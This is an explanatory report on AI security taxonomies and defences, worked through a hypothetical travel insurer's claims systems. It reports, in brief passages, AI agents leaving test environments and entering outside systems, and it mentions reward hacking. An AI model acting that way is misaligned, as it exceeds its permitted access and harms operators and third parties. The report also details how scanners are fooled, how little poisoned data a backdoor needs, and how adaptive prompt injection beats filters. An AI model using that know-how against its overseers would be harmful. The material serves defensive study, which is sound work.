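NIST's work has moved beyond attacks since its 2025 taxonomy. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public for information about AI agent security. FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices* quotes the request's warning about hijacking and backdoors, both of which involve an attacker. The request also covered harm from uncompromised models.

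The May slides proposed two categories. The AI system is the "object" when someone compromises its confidentiality, integrity or availability. It is the "subject" when its use or failure causes harm without anyone compromising its security, as with invented facts, reward hacking or help with a crime.

Later in 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their agents had entered outside organisations' systems during tests. On 16 October, NIST and two other US agencies published voluntary practices for companies that train or test such agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains their new term, "SI control incident", which means an agent took significant "uninstructed" actions that broke its operator's rules or security measures. An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If hidden text in an email makes the insurer's assistant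 pay a false claim, the payment doesn't count as uninstructed, because an attacker directed it.

NIST plans to keep the two kinds of incident apart in its main guidance on incident response, SP 800-61. According to MeriTalk, it is considering a Part A for cybersecurity incidents and a possible Part B for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The plan has no deadlines, and NIST expects its scope to change as people comment.

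An executive at the security company Mitiga argues in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the October definition creates a blind spot for victims by leaving out prompt injection and backdoored models. The criticism is partly unfair, since those cases already count as cybersecurity incidents and NIST's other guidance covers them. But the omission can still cause a problem if attacks and accidents have separate plans, because the insurer may have to choose one before it knows what caused a strange payment.

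The answer can also depend on who keeps the record. Suppose an AI company's agent leaves its test environment and breaks into the insurer's server. The AI company would record a control incident with no attacker, while the insurer would record a break-in and respond as it would to any other intruder. National Law Review notes that the two types of incident can overlap in this way. A national count that added up both companies' reports would include the same event twice.

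Another group of incidents fits neither description. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, points out that an attacker may use AI only as a tool, for instance to write a better phishing email. No AI system is the target, so the insurer could be the victim even if it has no AI. NIST's working definition of an attack on AI leaves out this kind of deception, as do most threat taxonomies for AI systems.

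Evidence about whether the two kinds of incident need different responses would settle the dispute. NIST is considering tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an invented emergency, and one of these could test this. The organisers would give several teams the same false payment without revealing its cause. If the teams that planned for an attack and those that planned for an accident took the same first steps, such as freezing payments and saving the logs, one plan would do for the first few hours. The insurer could then record the cause as "unknown" until the investigation ended. Longer-term repairs would probably still differ, because blocking a forger's email address would not fix an assistant that misreads policies.

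### Whether the words match

Two teams that agree on scope can still misunderstand each other because they use the same word differently or use different words for the same thing.

NIST files membership inference and model extraction under privacy, while Siva Kumar and colleagues file both under confidentiality. Neither word fits both attacks well. A manager who saw "privacy compromise" in a report about a copied classifier might prepare to notify customers unnecessarily.

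"Confidentiality" has the opposite problem. Siva Kumar and colleagues define it as ensuring that only authorised people can access the data, algorithm and model. But in membership inference, the attacker learns that someone's record was in the training data by sending only permitted queries, without opening the data. Vassilev and colleagues similarly note that cryptography can keep data confidential throughout training, but the finished model's answers may still reveal something about the people in the data. The insurer could avoid both words by recording what leaked and whom it concerned.

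*Model poisoning* can refer to what the attacker changed or to what was damaged. NIST uses it in the first sense. Siva Kumar and colleagues have a single category for poisoning. They say the attacker "contaminates" the model, but their examples use bad data. A supplier who warns an insurer of a "poisoned model" might therefore mean that someone edited the weights or that the training set contained false records. In the second case, retraining on the same data would bring the problem back.

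The schemes also differ on when poisoning can happen. NIST's glossary defines it as interference during training. An intruder's edits to the weights of a model already in use would fall outside that definition, but OWASP's Machine Learning Top 10 would count them as model poisoning, and the AI Exchange has a separate threat for them. Ordinary malware in a model file also seems to fall outside NIST's taxonomy, though a reader could reasonably argue that it belongs, because NIST's text gives the example of suppliers adding malicious code to a model. ATLAS's entry for compromised models, reproduced in MITRE D3FEND's *Model*, covers both ordinary malware and attacks specific to AI.

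NIST uses "jailbreak" in two ways within one document. The glossary defines it as an attack by the system's main user to get around restrictions on its output. The chapter on indirect prompt injection, however, describes jailbreaks that are hidden in material the model reads and that replace the system prompt with the attacker's instructions. In that case the attacker is an outsider, and the user may be the victim. One of NIST's diagrams also uses the label "Prompt Injection/Jailbreaking", as if the two were the same.

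The difference affects what the insurer does next. If a customer typed the jailbreak, the insurer could close the customer's account. If the jailbreak was on a web page that the assistant read for the customer, closing the account would punish the wrong person.

*Misuse* is the most confusing of these words, with at least four meanings.

| Where | What "misuse" means | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
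| NIST's 2025 taxonomy | Getting around the owner's technical restrictions | A customer tricks the assistant into writing a phishing email |
| NIST's May 2026 slides | Using an AI system to cause harm, whether or not it has restrictions | A criminal uses the assistant to write one, and nothing stops him |
| Siva Kumar and colleagues | Breaking the technical rules about access | An intruder logs in with a stolen password |
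| OWASP's agentic list | Harmful use of an agent's tools | The assistant pays the same claim ten times |

The first two meanings could cause confusion within NIST's own work. The customer's trick is misuse in the taxonomy, but under the May slides it might count as an attack, because it involves a prompt injection, or as misuse, because it helps with a crime. If NIST goes ahead with separate parts of SP 800-61, a responder who looked up "misuse" could consult the wrong one. In Siva Kumar and colleagues' table, the trick probably wouldn't be misuse, because the customer used the assistant through its normal page.

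These disputes over words are easier to settle than the disputes over scope, because better definitions could resolve most of them. A useful definition would state who acts, what they change or obtain, and when. NIST could test a draft by giving analysts from several companies short descriptions of incidents and asking which term applies to each. Where many of the analysts disagreed, the definition would need more work. Until then, the insurer's contracts and incident reports should describe the event itself, as in "a customer's prompt got the assistant to write a phishing email", because that will still be clear after the next edition changes the meaning of "misuse".

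## Trusted suppliers, data sanitising and other defences before release

The travel insurer has to choose a defence whatever it calls an attack, and some defences work only before a system goes live. The table lists the usual defences against supply-chain and development threats. The ATLAS numbers come from MITRE's July 2026 release, and the NIST pairings from the March 2025 taxonomy.

| Threat | Usual defences | Schemes that recommend them |
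|---|---|---|
| Malicious code in a model file | Safe file formats, scanning, restricted loading, signatures | ATLAS: Vulnerability Scanning (M0016), Restrict Library Loading (M0011), Code Signing (M0013) |
| Compromised library | Trusted sources, signatures, scanning, bills of materials | ATLAS: M0013, M0016, AI Bill of Materials (M0023); OWASP's supply-chain entries |
| Backdoored model from a supplier | Vetting, signatures, tests for triggers, model inspection | ATLAS: M0013, Validate AI Model (M0008); NIST: inspection; OWASP: trusted sources, signatures |
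| Poisoned outside data | Checksums, provenance records, filtering | ATLAS: Verify AI Artifacts (M0014), Maintain AI Dataset Provenance (M0025), Sanitize Training Data (M0007); NIST: all three |
| Poisoned internal data | Access control, sanitising, robust training | ATLAS: Control Access to AI Models and Data at Rest (M0005), M0007; NIST: all three; OWASP's AI Exchange: data quality control, robust models |
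| Backdoor planted through data | Outlier removal, trigger reconstruction, model inspection | ATLAS: M0007, M0008; NIST: all three |
| Altered training code | Access control, code review | OWASP's AI Exchange: security of the development environment; NIST: program verification, as a research idea |
| Stolen weights or training data | Access control, encryption | ATLAS: M0005, Encrypt Sensitive Information (M0012) |

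Vassilev and colleagues cite research on many of these defences and describe where they fail. MITRE explains each pairing of a mitigation with an attack technique in about a sentence. It rates the evidence for techniques but not for mitigations, so ATLAS readers can't tell which defences have been tested and which are only plausible.

### Vetting suppliers

To vet a supplier, the insurer asks who trained the model, what data and earlier models went into it, how the supplier tests a release and how it would report a problem. The insurer can reject suppliers who won't answer and write the others' answers into their contracts.

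Even honest suppliers may not know everything about the models they supply. A company that fine-tuned someone else's model, for example, can describe its own work but may know little about the original training. MITRE's *SAFEAI Full Report* warns that the origin of AI models is often unclear, and that outside libraries and pre-trained models may contain hidden flaws or malicious code.

A model file from a well-known company still needs checking. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) studied model files on Hugging Face that use Pickle, a format that can run code when someone opens the file. OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM had all published popular ones. Among the files that the hub's scanner marked "caution", the most popular came from NVIDIA and had 1.5 million downloads a month. This doesn't suggest that these companies acted maliciously, but a buyer who trusts big names will still end up loading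 risky formats.

### What checksums and signatures prove

A checksum is a short value computed from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters a single byte. But an attacker who takes over the download page can replace both the file and its published checksum.

A digital signature solves this problem with a pair of keys:

1. The supplier computes the checksum of the finished model file.
2. It uses a private key, which only the supplier should have, to produce a signature from that checksum.
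3. The insurer downloads the file and the signature, and gets the supplier's public key from a source it already trusts.
4. The insurer's software computes the checksum again and uses the public key to test whether the signature matches.

A valid signature proves that someone with the supplier's private key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the model was clean at the time. The supplier may have planted a backdoor or unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data. Anyone who steals the key can also produce valid signatures.

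An attack on the supplier's own systems can have the same result. Smith and Ingram describe configuration errors in the automated build process for TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning framework. These errors would have let an attacker create malicious releases. If the supplier signs whatever its build process produces, a malicious release would carry a genuine signature.

Signatures work well against impostors. The fake torchtriton package came from someone outside the PyTorch project, so an installer that accepted only packages signed by the project would have rejected it. Checking signatures would also reveal whether someone had swapped a model file on a download site.

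In its entry on code signing, MITRE accurately claims only that a signature shows nobody has manipulated the model "after signing took place". But MITRE overstates what signatures can do in its entry on verifying artifacts, where it recommends checking them to ensure that "unsafe" models and data don't enter the system.

RAND's guide *Securing the AI Lifecycle* pairs checksums and signatures with OWASP's entries on data poisoning (ML02, and LLM03 in the 2023 numbering). This pairing is only partly right. Checksums would detect an intruder's edits to the insurer's stored receipts if the edits were made after the checksums were recorded, but they would not detect a bribed contractor's false labels, which would already be in the file by then.

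Checksums are more useful for datasets that are lists of web addresses. Vassilev and colleagues recommend that the publisher record a checksum for the content at each address, so that the downloader can discard anything that no longer matches. This prevents an attacker from poisoning the dataset by buying an expired domain and replacing its pages. But a page also fails the check if its owner corrects a spelling mistake, so the dataset shrinks over time.

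### Provenance records and bills of materials

A provenance record lists a dataset's origin and every later change to it. For the receipt classifier, it would show which customer sent each image, who labelled it and who edited the label. An AI bill of materials gives similar information about every component of a product.

Both records are mainly useful after someone reports a problem, since neither detects an attack. If researchers announce that a public model contains a backdoor, the insurer can search its bills of materials and within minutes find every product that uses the model. Without them, engineers would have to inspect each product. With a good provenance record, the insurer can also remove one dishonest contractor's labels and keep everyone else's.

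MITRE advises developers to sign the parts of a bill of materials that track where models and data came from. Signing stops an outsider from changing these records unnoticed, but a supplier can still sign false ones.

### Safe formats and restricted loading

A Pickle file is a list of instructions that Python carries out to rebuild a model. Most of them put numbers and names in the right places, but others can import a function from installed software and run it. In the simplest attack, one instruction imports the function that executes operating-system commands, and another calls it with a command the attacker wrote.

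Safetensors and GGUF, two newer formats, store only data in a fixed layout. They contain no instructions for a program to run, so this kind of attack cannot work. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found Pickle files in 929 of them (9.3%). Most popular new models now seem not to use Pickle, although Smith and Ingram wrote in 2025 that developers had few alternatives to it. ATLAS has no separate mitigation for choosing a safe format, although two of its entries warn about Pickle.

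When the insurer needs a model that exists only as a Pickle file, it can use a restricted loader, which carries out instructions only if they use functions on an approved list and stops if it finds anything else. Harmless models sometimes use unusual functions, so the loader may refuse them too. Qin and colleagues report that PickleBall, a restricted loader built by other researchers, refused 51 of 252 harmless models in its own evaluation. It refused 36 of the 51 models from YOLO, a popular family of object detectors.

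Smith and Ingram also recommend testing a new model on an isolated machine. If the file tries to contact an unknown server as it loads, the insurer's engineers can see the attempt and the attacker receives nothing. The test is less reliable against code that waits for a certain date or checks whether it is on a test machine.

### How accurate scanners are

A scanner reads a model file's instructions without running them and compares the functions they import with lists of safe and dangerous ones. However, harmless models and attacks can import the same function. For example, many YOLO models use Python's `getattr` function to rebuild their parts, and an attacker can use it to reach a dangerous function.

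Qin and colleagues tested three public scanners on 715 files. Of these, 706 were real models from Hugging Face that they had inspected by hand and found harmless. The other nine were demonstration attacks. Seven hid the Pickle instructions where a scanner wouldn't check, and two altered a table that Python uses to look up functions, so the dangerous function's name never appeared as an import.

| Scanner | Files it could scan | Harmless files it flagged | Seven hidden-instruction attacks | Two lookup-table attacks |
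|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 69.8% | 4.2% | Could not scan | Missed both |
| PickleScan | 97.5% | 25.4% | Could not scan | Flagged both |
| Fickling | 98.3% | 99.6% | Could not scan | Could not scan |

The percentages of flagged files count only files the scanner could read. Fickling flagged almost everything because its default list of approved functions leaves out functions that machine-learning libraries normally need.

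False alarms matter because malicious files are probably rare. Suppose the insurer scans 1,000 Pickle files and one is malicious. At PickleScan's false-alarm rate, the insurer's engineers would also have to examine about 250 harmless files, and they would soon be tempted to approve everything.

Qin and colleagues built their own scanner, DITTO, to reduce this work. It simulates the loading process, records how the file would use each suspicious function and discards the routine steps. In one example this cut 258 steps to two. A language model then assesses whether the remaining steps look like an attack. On a larger set of 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, DITTO caught every attack and flagged 0.7% of the harmless files on average over three runs. At that rate, the insurer's 1,000 files would produce about seven false alarms.

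The comparison probably favours DITTO somewhat, because two-thirds of the test files came from the researchers' study of where existing scanners fail. A scanner that uses a language model may also be vulnerable to prompt injection, since the steps it reads can include text the attacker wrote.

Changing a file's extension can fool a simpler scanner. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes tests of the scanners built into Hugging Face. PickleScan recognised a malicious Pickle file with the extension .pkl or .pt, but reported "not a pickle" when the researchers uploaded the same file as .json or .keras. Another scanner caught a plain Pickle file but missed two attack files in Skops, a different model format. Hugging Face runs several scanners and shows the most severe verdict, which reduces missed attacks but means that one oversensitive scanner can cause a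 false alarm.

These studies don't establish how many malicious files are on the hub. Of the 9,544 Pickle files in Qin and colleagues' survey, Hugging Face had labelled 21 "unsafe", and all 21 turned out to be harmless. However, the researchers inspected by hand only those 21 and the 685 files with no valid scan result, not the 8,838 marked "safe" or "caution". They also looked only at popular repositories, and the malicious models that others found in 2024 and 2025 may have had few downloads.

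These scanners don't look for backdoors in the weights. Accordingly, ATLAS links vulnerability scanning to malicious files but not to its technique for manipulating a model.

### How little poison an attacker needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the earlier assumption that an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data. That assumption made large models look safer, because 0.1% of a huge dataset is more text than most attackers could plant. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

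The researchers trained language models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They scaled the training text with model size, at about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. They also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the training text and ran each combination three times, for 72 models in total.

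Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The goal was to make the model write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. The researchers measured perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict, and counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training text.

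Fine-tuning, which is more relevant to the insurer, gave a similar result. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a public model from Meta, on examples that taught it to obey harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success. The insurer therefore can't rely on a large set of clean customer replies to cancel the effect of a few bad ones.

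Souly and colleagues tested a simple behaviour, producing gibberish, and a backdoor that makes a model approve false claims might need more examples. They did not test whether these backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, they taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German at a trigger. Further training on clean text gradually weakened that backdoor, at a speed that depended on how they had planted it.

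The study also did not test whether the poison could get past a filter. Several hundred random tokens would be easy to spot, but poison for the German backdoor could consist of readable sentences. The results show how much poison has to reach the model, but a defender still has to work out how much would get through.

The result does change how a defender should judge a filter. If a filter removes 90% of poisoned documents, an attacker who plants 1,000 gets 100 through, which was too few in this experiment, but one who plants 2,500 gets 250 through. The defender therefore needs to know both the filter's removal rate and how many documents an attacker could plant, which may be a large number for public web text. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter enough of Wikipedia to control 0.27% of one common training dataset, more than 1,000 times the share that was enough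 to poison the largest model.

### Cleaning the data

The insurer can first use access control, so that only named people can add receipts or change labels, and log each change. This stops an intruder with an ordinary employee's password, but not a bribed contractor whose job is to write labels. To catch such a contractor, the insurer could have a second person label a random sample and look into disagreements.

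*Deduplication* removes repeated examples, which limits how much influence an attacker can gain by submitting the same thing many times. A program first deletes files with identical checksums, then compares the contents of the rest and deletes those that are too similar to one another. ATLAS records that the samples submitted in the VirusTotal attack shared between 74% and 98% of their code and all had the same creation time. Their checksums would have differed, so only the second step would have found them. An attacker who writes each example separately can evade both steps.

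*Outlier removal* discards examples that look unusual for their label. Suppose a program scores the insurer's batch of 11 receipts labelled "genuine" for irregular printing. Seven are genuine and unaltered. Two are forgeries that a bribed contractor has labelled genuine. The last two are genuine receipts on which an attacker has drawn a small blue star, hoping that the classifier will learn to treat the star as a sign that a receipt is genuine.

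| Receipts | Correct label? | Scores | Distance from the median (21) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven honest | Yes | 17, 18, 19, 20, 21, 22, 23 | 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2 | Kept |
| Two forgeries | No | 46, 49 | 25, 28 | Removed |
| Two with stars | Yes | 20, 21 | 1, 0 | Kept |

The filter first finds the median score, which is 21. It then finds the median of the 11 scores' distances from 21, which is 2. Finally, it removes any receipt whose score is more than three times that distance from the median, so it keeps scores from 15 to 27.

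The filter catches the crude poison but misses the correctly labelled poison, because a starred receipt is genuine and has normal printing. The insurer could add a score for blue ink, but it would first have to suspect blue ink, and many genuine receipts have blue logos. A forger who learned the limits could submit only forgeries that score 26 or 27. These would get through, though each would probably affect the classifier less than a cruder forgery. Vassilev and colleagues describe the same trade-off between how well an attack works and how easy it is to detect.

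*Filtering by influence or loss* rejects examples based on their effect on the model. An early method trains the model with and without each new example, and rejects the example if including it lowers accuracy. This would probably catch some of the mislabelled forgeries, but retraining a large model for every example would take far too much computation. A faster method discards the examples with the highest loss, a measure of how wrong the model is on each one. Mislabelled forgeries often have a high loss. Starred receipts pass both tests because they don't have a high loss or lower accuracy on ordinary receipts.

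Influence is more useful after an attack. If the insurer discovers that the classifier accepted a forgery with a star, it can trace which training examples contributed most to that decision, and this can lead investigators to the starred receipts. Vassilev and colleagues call this "poison forensics". It helps only after the backdoor has done some damage.

Some established sanitising methods have failed in tests against attackers who try to make poisoned data look normal. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study in which researchers planted backdoors in malware detectors without controlling any labels. The researchers attacked four types of model, using datasets of Windows programs, PDF files and Android apps. The ineffective methods included one that groups examples by how the model represents them internally.

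Attackers have also beaten the filters that discard suspicious updates in federated learning, by calculating the most harmful update that still looks normal. Both results predate the 250-document study and involve much smaller systems than a modern language model. Vassilev and colleagues nonetheless expect poison in a very large body of text to be hard to find.

### Robust training and tests for backdoors

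Some training methods reduce the effect of poisoned examples that get past the filters. With a *trimmed loss*, the program ignores the examples that the model currently gets most wrong. Like the loss filter, this helps against false labels but does little about starred receipts. It may also make the classifier worse at unusual but legitimate receipts, because the program ignores some of those too.

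*Partitioning* comes with a guarantee. The insurer uses a fixed rule to divide its receipts into, say, 50 groups, trains a separate classifier on each group and lets the classifiers vote. Each poisoned receipt is in only one group, so it can change at most one vote. If *a* classifiers vote for the winning answer and *b* for the other, then *m* added receipts can't change the result as long as

*a* − *m* > *b* + *m*, or *m* < (*a* − *b*)/2.

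A vote of 40 to 10 is therefore safe against 14 poisoned receipts, whatever they look like and however they are labelled. However, each classifier learns from only a fiftieth of the data, so it will usually be less accurate. The method also scales badly, because a guarantee against 250 poisoned documents would require a lead of more than 500 votes, and nobody could afford to train the 501 or more large language models needed.

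The insurer can also test the finished model. In *trigger reconstruction*, a program searches for a small pattern that makes the classifier accept almost any forgery. Without a backdoor, the program would normally have to change much of the image, so finding such a small pattern suggests a backdoor. The insurer could then retrain the classifier to ignore the pattern. Most trigger reconstruction methods assume that the trigger has a fixed shape and position, but newer triggers can move around the image or differ from one image to the next.

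In *model inspection*, defenders look for signs of a backdoor in the model itself. They can train a second model to distinguish clean models from backdoored ones, but they first have to train thousands of both kinds as examples. For language models, researchers are trying to identify the internal features that represent a backdoor.

Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that, without assumptions about the attack, a backdoor can't be distinguished from a natural pattern in the data. For example, if a hotel chain printed a blue star on all its receipts, the classifier could reasonably learn that receipts with the star are usually genuine. The attacker's star could look the same statistically, so to recognise the backdoor, a person would have to know that no such hotel chain exists.

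Because of these limits, Vassilev and colleagues also recommend treating a model as an untrusted part of the system. The insurer could assume that its classifier may have a backdoor and cap the payout for any single approved receipt.

### Which pairings have evidence behind them

The best-supported defences are safe file formats against malicious code, signatures against later tampering, and partitioning against a limited number of poisoned examples. Their protection follows from how they work, as long as the software is correct. Scanning has been measured directly, and the results support using it to choose which files a person should examine, but not to prove that a file is safe.

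The evidence that sanitising works is reasonably good for false labels and other crude attacks, especially when the attacker controls much of the data, but poor for correctly labelled backdoors. ATLAS recommends sanitising for poisoning in general, so a team that follows this recommendation could easily expect too much from it.

Other pairings of defences with threats seem to be based mostly on custom. Vetting is sensible, but the schemes don't include figures for how many bad models it stops. MITRE links bills of materials to data poisoning because they can reveal "untrustworthy model artifacts", but that is a reason to use them against bad models. RAND pairs secure enclaves with model inversion. Enclaves protect data from intruders during processing, but model inversion needs only the finished model's answers to users.

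The insurer can rely less on this custom by measuring the defences itself. Its testers could add 50 starred receipts to a copy of the training data, run each defence in turn and count how many stars are left. They could then train a classifier on the remaining data and check whether a forged receipt with a star gets through.

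## Defences for systems in use

Once its models are running, the travel insurer also has to limit what goes in, what comes out and what its assistant may do, because supplier checks and clean training data can't stop a forger from uploading a retouched receipt to an uncompromised classifier. Two of the main defences, in bold below, have to be applied earlier because they change how the model learns. Most of the pairings come from Vassilev and colleagues.

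| Threat | Defences in the running system | Defences to build in earlier | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Voting over noisy copies of an input | **Adversarial training**; formal verification | Lower accuracy and high computing costs |
| Membership inference, data reconstruction | Less detailed answers | **Differential privacy** | Lower accuracy; bare labels can still reveal membership |
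| Model extraction | Query limits, monitoring, less detailed answers | Designs that leak less through the hardware | Attackers can use many accounts |
| Resource exhaustion | Quotas on time, text and spending | Software that can enforce the quotas | An attacker can use up a shared quota |
| Theft of the system prompt | Comparing replies with the prompt | Keeping secrets out of the prompt | Reworded leaks may get through |
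| Direct prompt injection | Filters, output checks, tool limits, account suspension | Model training | Attackers adapt |
| Indirect prompt injection | Filters, output checks, tool limits, human approval | Model training; separating instructions from data | Attackers adapt; the agent can do less |

### Adversarial training against evasion

Ordinary training searches for weights *θ* that make the average loss small. The loss *L* measures how wrong the model *f* is on an input *x* whose correct label is *y*. In adversarial training, the developers want the loss to stay small even after an attacker has made the worst possible change *δ* within a limit *r*:

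min over *θ* of the average of [ max over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *r* of *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*), *y*) ]

The inner "max" is the attacker's problem and the outer "min" is the defender's. The training program alternates between the two:

1. It takes a batch of receipts and keeps the weights fixed.
2. For each receipt, it searches for the permitted change that raises the loss most.
3. It keeps the correct label, so an altered forgery still counts as a forgery.
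4. It adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered receipts, then starts again with another batch.

If the search in step 2 takes ten rounds, training needs roughly 11 times as much computation as usual. A weak search gives weak protection, because the model learns to resist only the changes the search finds.

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. In a simple classifier that adds up weighted features, an attacker who can shift every feature by up to *r* can lower the score for the right answer by up to *r* × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + …). Suppose paper texture differs by 0.2 on average between genuine and forged receipts, and a forger can shift it by 0.3. The forger can wipe out the difference, so training pushes the weight on texture towards zero. This makes the classifier less accurate on unaltered receipts, where texture is a useful clue.

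The size of the loss depends on the data, the model and *r*, so the insurer would have to measure it. If the classifier rejected 4% of genuine receipts instead of 2%, an insurer that handles 10,000 genuine receipts a month would wrongly reject another 200. The defence may not be worth the extra rejections if forgers use crude methods such as cropping, as the criminals who evaded the phishing detector did, because training against small changes to each pixel gives no guarantee against such methods.

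Two other defences come with proofs. In *randomised smoothing*, a program adds different random noise to many copies of a receipt, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. If that answer is far more common than any other, no change to the receipt below a certain total size can alter the result, though there is a very small probability that this guarantee is wrong. The guarantee covers only some receipts, and the classifier has to run many times for each one. *Formal verification* can prove that no permitted change alters a given answer, but it works only on fairly small networks.

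Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that detecting altered images is as hard as classifying them correctly, and one team bypassed ten detection methods.

### Differential privacy against membership inference

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect what a training program produces. Let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ in one person's record, and let *M* be the training program, which includes some randomness. *M* is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

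Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

Here *δ* is a small probability that the guarantee fails, not a change to an image. A smaller *ε* gives more privacy.

When *ε* = 1 and *δ* = 0, e^*ε* is about 2.72. If an attacker initially thinks there is a 50% chance that Anna's medical claim was in the training data, studying the finished model can raise the odds from 1:1 to at most 2.72:1, a probability of 73%. An attack that wrongly names 1% of outsiders as members can correctly name at most 2.72% of the real members. These limits hold for every method of attack, including future ones.

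The protection is weaker for people with several records. If Anna made five claims and each claim has a limit of *ε* = 1, the limit for Anna is *ε* = 5, or odds of 148:1. The insurer should therefore define a "record" as everything about one customer.

To train a model this way, developers usually cap each record's influence at every training step and then add random noise. Both measures reduce accuracy, probably most for rare kinds of claim, because noise hides weak patterns more easily. The trade-off is easiest to calculate for a simple count, where the standard method adds noise with an average size of 1/*ε*. If the insurer had 40 fraudulent claims, the figure it publishes will be off by 1 on average at *ε* = 1, and by 10 at *ε* = 0.1. An error of 10 is 25% of 40 but only 0.25% of 4,000, so privacy reduces accuracy less when there are more data.

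Organisations often choose a large *ε* to keep their results useful. The 2020 US Census release used *ε* = 19.61, which would allow odds of about 330 million to one. The formula alone guarantees almost nothing at that level, but it describes the worst case, and actual leakage may be far lower. Vassilev and colleagues therefore also recommend testing. An auditor can add recognisable fake records, called canaries, to the training data and then try to detect them in the finished model.

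If the insurer has already released a model, it can limit the model's output to labels without confidence scores, which gives attackers less information. This is a weak substitute, however, because researchers have carried out membership inference with labels alone.

### Query limits and quotas

Query limits make extraction slower. If the receipt classifier were a logistic regression with 1,000 features and returned exact probabilities, an attacker would need 1,001 well-chosen queries to copy it. With a limit of 50 queries a day, this would take 21 days from one account, but an attacker with 21 accounts could finish in a day. The insurer would therefore have to make accounts hard to open, for instance by tying each one to a paid policy.

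Returning only "accepted" or "referred" would probably help more, and customers don't need the probabilities. The insurer can also monitor for accounts that send hundreds of nearly identical receipts. Monitoring works less well when the attacker wants an imitation of the model rather than its exact weights, because ordinary-looking queries are enough. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic calls one form of imitation, training another model on Claude's outputs, "illicit distillation". Vassilev and colleagues warn that determined attackers with enough resources can get around both limits and monitoring.

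The insurer could defend against resource exhaustion by capping the computing time, amount of text and number of tool calls for each claim. It also needs a quota for each customer, because an attacker could use up a shared daily limit and leave the assistant unavailable to everyone else for the rest of the day.

### Filters and training against prompt injection

The insurer has more defences to choose from against prompt injection, but their test scores are harder to trust. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gave an early demonstration. The researchers tested an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models, in AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tasks. Each test gave the agent a legitimate task and data that contained an instruction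 to do something harmful. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time, but new attacks developed against this model succeeded 81% of the time, even on different tasks from those used to develop them.

Repeated attempts also helped attackers, raising the average success rate across five harmful tasks from 57% on one attempt to 80% after 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate after 25 would be 1 − 0.43²⁵, or almost 100%. The observed rate was lower because some tasks were much harder to hijack than others, so the average may differ greatly from the rate for the one task the insurer cares about.

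Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion on a larger scale in *The Attacker Moves Second*, which tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. Most of these defences were originally published with attack success rates near zero.

- *Special prompts* mark which text to trust, or repeat the user's request after the untrusted text. Attack success went from as low as 1% with known attacks to above 95%.
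- *Model training* teaches a model to ignore planted instructions. One trained model, Meta SecAlign, went from 2% to 96%.
- *Input filters* are separate models that look for injections. Attackers beat three of the four more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time.

The researchers used different tests for different defences, so these figures can't show which is best. The attackers also had a lot of computing power and could see the filters' confidence scores. A stranger who emails the insurer gets much less feedback, and Nasr and colleagues agree that filters can still stop unsophisticated attacks. But adding more filters didn't solve the problem, and human attackers with limited information succeeded in every scenario they tried.

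*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites another test, in which adaptive attackers beat each of eight defences against indirect injection more than half the time. The paper argues for combining different kinds of evidence, especially evidence that an attacker can't easily fake, such as where a piece of text came from. This could work better than using several filters that all check the wording, since they may miss the same attacks.

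Filters can also stop an agent from doing its job. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a test of PromptGuard, a filter that discards any document it flags. During one attack, the agent it protected finished only 16.19% of its users' tasks. At the insurer, such a filter might discard a genuine claim because it contained a suspicious sentence, and the customer might never get an answer.

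The same article covers research on training small models to resist injection. The researchers retrained one copy of a model on 7,132 successful attacks from one tool, and another copy on 4,282 from a second tool. On 40 difficult tasks, new attacks hijacked the first copy up to 19 times and the second up to 11 times. The sample is small, but the larger collection gave worse protection in three of four such comparisons, probably because it contained many versions of the same few attacks.

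The researchers' own method, PIPETTE, rewards variety in the training attacks and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, and persistent, adaptive attacks succeeded up to 10% of the time on the difficult tasks. The training doesn't necessarily reduce performance on ordinary tasks, since one model completed 64.95% of them after training and 61.86% before.

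### What newer models can resist

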